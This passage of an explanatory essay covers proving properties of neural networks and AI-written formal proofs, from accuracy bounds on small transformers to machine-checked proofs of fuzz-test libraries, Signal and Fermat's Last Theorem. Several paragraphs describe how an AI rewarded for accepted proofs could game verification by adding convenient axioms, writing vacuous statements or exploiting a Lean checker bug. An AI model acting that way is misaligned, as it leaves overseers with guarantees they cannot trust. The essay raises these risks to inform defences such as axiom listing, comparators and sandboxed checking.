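| Proof strategy | Operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 64⁴ inputs | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
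| Also use the explanation to treat many inputs together | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a refinement for adding worst cases | About 2 million | 34.9% |

The second strategy relies on a theorem about this kind of transformer. If the network gives the right answer on certain simpler inputs, which have the same largest and last numbers as the original input, it also gives the right answer on the original. The third strategy replaces parts of the network with simpler approximations and assumes the worst case for the rest.

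The refinement in the last two rows addresses the problem from the two-node example. When two parts of a calculation depend on the same number, a proof that finds the worst case for each part separately may use a different value of that number in each. Gross and colleagues moved the shared variation into one of the parts, which doubled the proved accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

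They also found that a more faithful explanation gave a better bound for proofs of the same length. This is encouraging for people who hope that understanding a network will make it easier to verify. But a guarantee of 95.3 percent accuracy still allows an error rate of up to 4.7 percent, nearly 60 times the networks' actual rate of about 0.08 percent. A company worried about one lost archive in a million jobs would need a far tighter proof. The bound also assumes that all inputs are equally likely, which is true of the exercise but not of a company's files.

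The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless noise. An explanation leaves out small, irregular parts of the weights. Their effects largely cancel in practice, but a proof must allow for them all adding up unless it establishes that they cancel. If each of 50 layers could enlarge an error by 10 percent, the final error could be about 117 times the original. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, the proved limit on the combined error was orders of magnitude above the actual error, which made the accuracy bound worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

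Later work has extended the method to other small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies networks that add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. It explains one part of the network as approximating an area with rectangles, whose widths and heights come from the weights. The aim is a bound that can be computed in time proportional to the number of weights plus the number of inputs, rather than their product. With a million of each, that would be two million steps instead of a trillion.

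*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) cites a 2025 result on networks that learn a more general family of operations, where a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound without a longer proof. The paper also outlines how a proof could, in principle, be built from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features people may be able to interpret. When several features act on the same node, their interaction adds an error that the proof has to bound.

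*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents methods for BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and for models the size of GPT-2, which was released in 2019. The methods certify statements about where a model directs its attention across a whole neighbourhood of inputs. In one test, neighbourhoods based on groups of five paraphrases revealed a difference between two parts of BERT-tiny that a standard ε-ball could not. This makes the explanation more trustworthy, but it is far from enough to predict which files a model will delete.

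### Extracting a program

Tegmark's proposal avoids much of this difficulty by replacing the network with a program extracted from it, as in his demonstration with binary addition.

To see how this can work, suppose a network reads two binary numbers one digit at a time, starting from the right. After each step, it stores a few decimal numbers as its internal state. If these always fall into two tight clusters, one cluster probably means "carry 0" and the other "carry 1". There are then only eight combinations of two digits and a carry. A program can record what the network does in each, and search for a short formula that fits:

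a + b + c = s + 2c′

Here a and b are the digits, c is the old carry, s is the digit to write down and c′ is the new carry. Repeating this step for every digit gives a complete program.

The proof uses induction. Suppose that after k digits, the sum of the two numbers read so far equals the result written so far plus c × 2ᵏ. The next digits add (a + b) × 2ᵏ to the sum. By the formula, the new sum equals the old result plus s × 2ᵏ plus c′ × 2ᵏ⁺¹, so the equality also holds after k + 1 digits. It holds at the start, when everything is 0, so it holds for numbers of any length.

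This proof doesn't involve the network's weights. If the extraction had gone wrong, the proof would have failed for the resulting program, and no one would need to find out why. But the proof covers only the program. A developer who wants to keep using the network has to prove that the network matches the program on every input, and then compounding noise becomes a problem again.

According to Gross and colleagues, Michaud and colleagues have automated the extraction of programs from recurrent networks, which read their input step by step, when the internal state consists of two numbers. Doing the same for a language model would be far harder. Whether a model treats a file as disposable may depend on thousands of weak clues, and a program that used them all might be as hard to read as the weights.

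Even a short, readable program would need a specification before it could be verified. Dafny could check the extracted addition program because addition has a specification, but "disposable" has none, for the same reasons that damage is hard to define. Reading the program could still help the company, since an engineer who found a line that deletes every folder named "tmp" could ask the laboratory about it before anyone ran the program.

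## What changes when AI makes proofs cheap

Until recently, the company could have had a good specification for its storage gatekeeper but no proof that the gatekeeper met it, because a specialist would have had to write the proof by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues conceded in 2024 that this took a great deal of labour. Dickson doubted that year that AI would help much before it was too late.

The standard example of how much work a proof took was seL4, the core of an operating system, which controls how other programs use a machine's memory and hardware. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that seL4's developers spent 20 person-years and wrote 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C code, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. For CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, Dafny's blog (2025) gives a ratio of eight to one. At seL4's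 rate, verifying a gatekeeper with 1,000 lines of code would take one specialist more than two years, and any later change to the code could break the proof.

In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would make such proofs far cheaper. Language models often invent things, but he argued this does little harm in a proof, because the checker rejects every invalid attempt and the model has to try again. The model gets reliable feedback without anyone reading its work. ARIA had changed its plans a month earlier, partly because it expected AI to improve this quickly. Several teams had results within a year.

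### From tests to theorems

Google's OSS-Fuzz project looks for bugs in widely used open-source software by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short piece of code that passes an arbitrary string of bytes to a library. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a collaboration with the formal methods company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for 123 of the libraries OSS-Fuzz tests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

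The researchers expressed the expected outcome of each test as a statement about the compiled program, meaning the instructions that the processor runs. In simplified form, the statement is

for every input x smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally when run on x

A normal exit excludes crashes, failed assertions (checks in the code) and memory-safety errors, such as writing data past the end of the space reserved for it. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, a proof language like Lean, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The kernel is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic.

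The proof covers every possible input below 64 MB. A fuzz test can run for years and still try hardly any of them, because the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the proofs' total length in its title, and OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines for a program with 18,000 machine instructions. The seL4 team wrote 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, a pace at which 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years. This comparison overstates Claude's achievement, though, because a longer proof isn't necessarily better. The seL4 proof also establishes that the kernel meets its specification, which is much harder than showing that a program doesn't crash.

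If a bug makes a statement about a program false, the statement can't be proved, and the step where the proof attempt fails often shows where the bug is. OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. These bug reports are useful even to people who don't trust the proofs. But where Claude had to change the code, the proof covers only the repaired program, so anyone still running the old version has no guarantee. Claude also found no proof for some entry points, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those.

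The guarantee also depends on a model of the computer, which includes a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical description of Linux. The program runs as a single thread, so it does one thing at a time, and it contains all of its code from the start instead of loading shared libraries. OpenNET lists faulty hardware and interactions between threads among the remaining risks. For the company, a proof about one program running alone couldn't rule out the earlier failure, in which two storage agents deleted both copies of a file because they checked at the same moment.

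Few company servers use RISC-V, but that limit is already becoming less important. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof that covers a program's entire run on an x86 processor under Linux. The x86 instruction set is much more common than RISC-V and harder to model. In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) described how Google DeepMind's agents had verified the code behind the encrypted messenger Signal for AArch64, the processor design in most phones. One of the properties they verified was forward secrecy, which means that somebody who steals a user's current keys can't read older messages.

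### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Claude has also written a much deeper proof. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, after a reviewer had exposed a serious gap in an earlier version. In 2024, mathematicians started translating the proof into Lean so that a computer could check it, and they expected this to take years. As Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports, Claude did it in 11 days.

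The result has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the main shared library of mathematics in Lean, and builds on 29,500 intermediate theorems. Dozens of Claude agents worked on it. At first they lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after researchers moved them to a platform that keeps a map of theorem statements and their dependencies, and they used this map to decide what to prove next. The only mathematical help from people was an occasional instruction about priorities.

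Claude followed a known proof, so the checking was the new part. The result matters for guarantees because it shows that a proof can now be extremely long and have many layers without anyone having to follow it. Formalising a proof also doesn't always take a large budget. The Fermat project used about six billion output tokens, but Anthropic researchers formalised another well-known result, Vinogradov's three primes theorem, in three days with three personal subscriptions.

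### A precise statement from the start

All of this is weaker evidence about open-ended tasks, because it was clear exactly what Claude had to prove. The statement of Fermat's theorem fits on one line. "Exits normally" is a sensible requirement for almost any program, whatever its purpose, and programmers had already written the fuzz tests.

A clean-up program that deletes the finance folder and then exits normally also meets that requirement. When the storage agent destroys a tax record, nothing crashes, and every command works as documented.

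The closest equivalent in ordinary software is a logic bug. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A prover can't use a rule until someone states it explicitly. Claude found some logic errors while trying to prove that programs never crash, but such a proof doesn't rule out other logic errors.

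Signal was harder to specify than the OSS-Fuzz libraries. A person had to guide the agent that wrote the specifications, and the 6.5 million lines of proof rely on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that no proof covers. Those 26,000 lines are three times the length of seL4's C code and would take 260 hours to review at 100 lines an hour, though other projects could reuse the processor description. Chaudhuri and colleagues could also draw on cryptographers' existing precise definitions of secure messaging, but there is no equivalent definition of a disposable file.

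Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, compares software to a car. A database is like the engine, since engineers can describe precisely what it should do. A user interface is like the seat, because no formula determines whether it is right. Keles calls formal verification of seat-like software hopeless, though he accepts that one can verify some of its properties. In the storage job, the delete command is like the engine, and the judgement that a folder is rubbish is like the seat.

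### How a checked proof can mislead

Even for engine-like software, a proof that passes the checker may establish less than it appears to. Keles points out that people don't need to review the proof, but they do need to review the definitions, the model of the software and the proof tool. A formal claim covers every case, so one mistake in any of these three can make it worthless. A bug report is much easier to check, because anyone can run the program on the reported input.

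The proved statement may be empty, like the tool-call rule in Moon and Varshney's experiment, which was true only because the record contained no calls. Other gaps are easier to miss. An engineer might ask for a proof that whenever the clean-up program finishes, every file it has deleted has a backup. A program that deletes 9,000 files without backups and then runs forever satisfies this, because the requirement applies only to programs that finish. If developers reward a model for every accepted proof and let it write the statements too, they may train it to write weak ones like this. The company could guard against this by listing plans that obviously destroy data and requiring a proof that each one violates the specification. That would expose the gap in the engineer's statement if the list includes a program that never finishes.

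The proof may also describe something other than the software people use. In *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, a post from the company Category Labs, engineers describe proving a property of a mathematical model of the balance checks for the blockchain Monad. They proved only later that the actual C++ function is equivalent to the model. Until then, a mistake in the C++ code would not have affected the proof. An AI can create the same gap by simplifying a complicated program and verifying the simpler version, even though the bugs may be in the complicated parts.

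Translation between programming languages is another source of error. In February 2026, Symbolic Software (2026) published five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company that promotes verified cryptography. Cryspen replied with *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, which describes how an earlier library, HACL*, is built. Programmers wrote most of it in a language designed for proofs. One tool translates this code into C, and a compiler turns the C into machine instructions. The translation tool and the compiler belong to the trusted base unless somebody has verified them as well.

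Proofs about compiled programs avoid this problem because they concern the instructions that run. Keles welcomes this but considers the remaining trusted base huge, since it includes the descriptions of the processor and Linux.

Testing can show how well a description matches reality. In Anthropic's study, researchers used AI to produce an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a mathematical description of the language. They then compared it with the standard interpreter on more than 1.7 million random programs. According to OpenNET, the results agreed in 99.95 percent of cases, and the differences came from known edge cases. The two interpreters therefore disagreed on about 850 programs, even though the proof was valid.

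### Axioms and proof checkers

Lean and Rocq also let users add axioms, which are statements that the checker accepts without proof. If an AI adds the axiom "every file has a second copy", it can easily prove that the gatekeeper never deletes a last copy. The checker accepts this proof even though it is useless to the company. A contradictory axiom is worse, because every statement follows from a contradiction, including 1 + 1 = 3.

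Reviewers can catch this by having the tool list the axioms a proof uses. Claude's proof of Fermat's theorem used only Lean's three standard axioms. A separate program, called a comparator, confirmed that the statement Claude proved was the same as the one already in Mathlib. This check guards against changed definitions. For example, if someone redefined "positive" so that no number qualified, they could prove a trivial statement that looks just like Fermat's theorem.

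Keles notes that comparators are becoming the standard way to validate new Lean proofs. But a comparator needs a trusted statement to compare with. People wrote one for Fermat's theorem before Claude began. The company could write one for its backup rule, but it doesn't know how to write one for "delete only files that nobody will need".

The proof tool can also be wrong. Kleppmann considered it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past a checker, because the checker is small and itself verified. Nine months later, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) presented a few lines of invalid proof that Lean accepted as correct. The bug was in a function that extracts part of a text, and it occurred when the requested position was extremely large. It affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it.

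The flaw was not in the kernel, so it doesn't refute Kleppmann's argument about the kernel. But a proof file passes through a lot of other software before a user sees a tick, and Lean can even run program code from the file while processing it. A capable AI trained to get proofs accepted might find such a flaw and use it. A safer procedure is to treat the proof file as untrusted, process it in a sandbox, and have a second, independently written kernel check the result. Ilunga discovered the flaw while using GPT-5.6 to review code, so AI can also help find such flaws before they are exploited.

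These problems are not new, but the effort that proofs required used to give readers some protection. When a few specialists spent years on seL4 or CompCert, their reputations depended on proving something worthwhile, and other experts examined the result closely. According to Keles, both still had bugs. He guesses that AI has led to perhaps 1,000 times as much "formally verified" software, far more than those experts can examine. He wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead specify which properties they have proved and what they have taken on trust.

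### What the company can now afford

The objection that proofs take too much work is now much weaker for the gatekeeper. An AI could prove that the compiled program never deletes an item without a verified backup, which would remove the need to trust the compiler. When engineers change the program, the AI can write a new proof. Other precisely specified parts of the system, such as the code that checks permissions, are also good candidates for proof.

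Proofs for individual plans also become more practical. The earlier gatekeeper needed a new proof for each plan, and few companies would pay a specialist to prove that one month's clean-up is safe. If an AI writes the proof, the company needs only a reliable checker, a specification and a good enough world model.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that specification and modelling have become the bottleneck. They discuss a report by Boris Cherny, who leads the work on Claude Code. He reported that Claude Opus 5.5 needed only a couple of short prompts to describe a software package in formal languages and propose 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus call this good news, but point out that such a run doesn't yet show whether the code is correct, because the model could find contradictions in the code's behaviour but couldn't determine everything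 the programmers wanted.

Faster proofs can still help people improve a specification. Category Labs found its first bug before programming had started, when engineers tried to prove a property of the written design. The storage manager could work in a similar way. Suppose she asks an AI to prove that no plan without delete commands can make the finance folder unrecoverable. The attempt fails, and the AI returns a counterexample, a plan that shortens a retention rule. She can then forbid such changes and try again. The AI will find this plan only if the world model includes retention rules. Few people could work this way when each attempt took a specialist months.

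AI-written proofs also do little to help guarantee a limit on how often the network misjudges files. Tools such as α,β-CROWN already run automatically, and saving human labour doesn't reduce the number of cases they have to check. An AI might find a shorter proof for a particular network, as Gross and colleagues did by hand for very small ones, but it would still need a definition of which files are needed.
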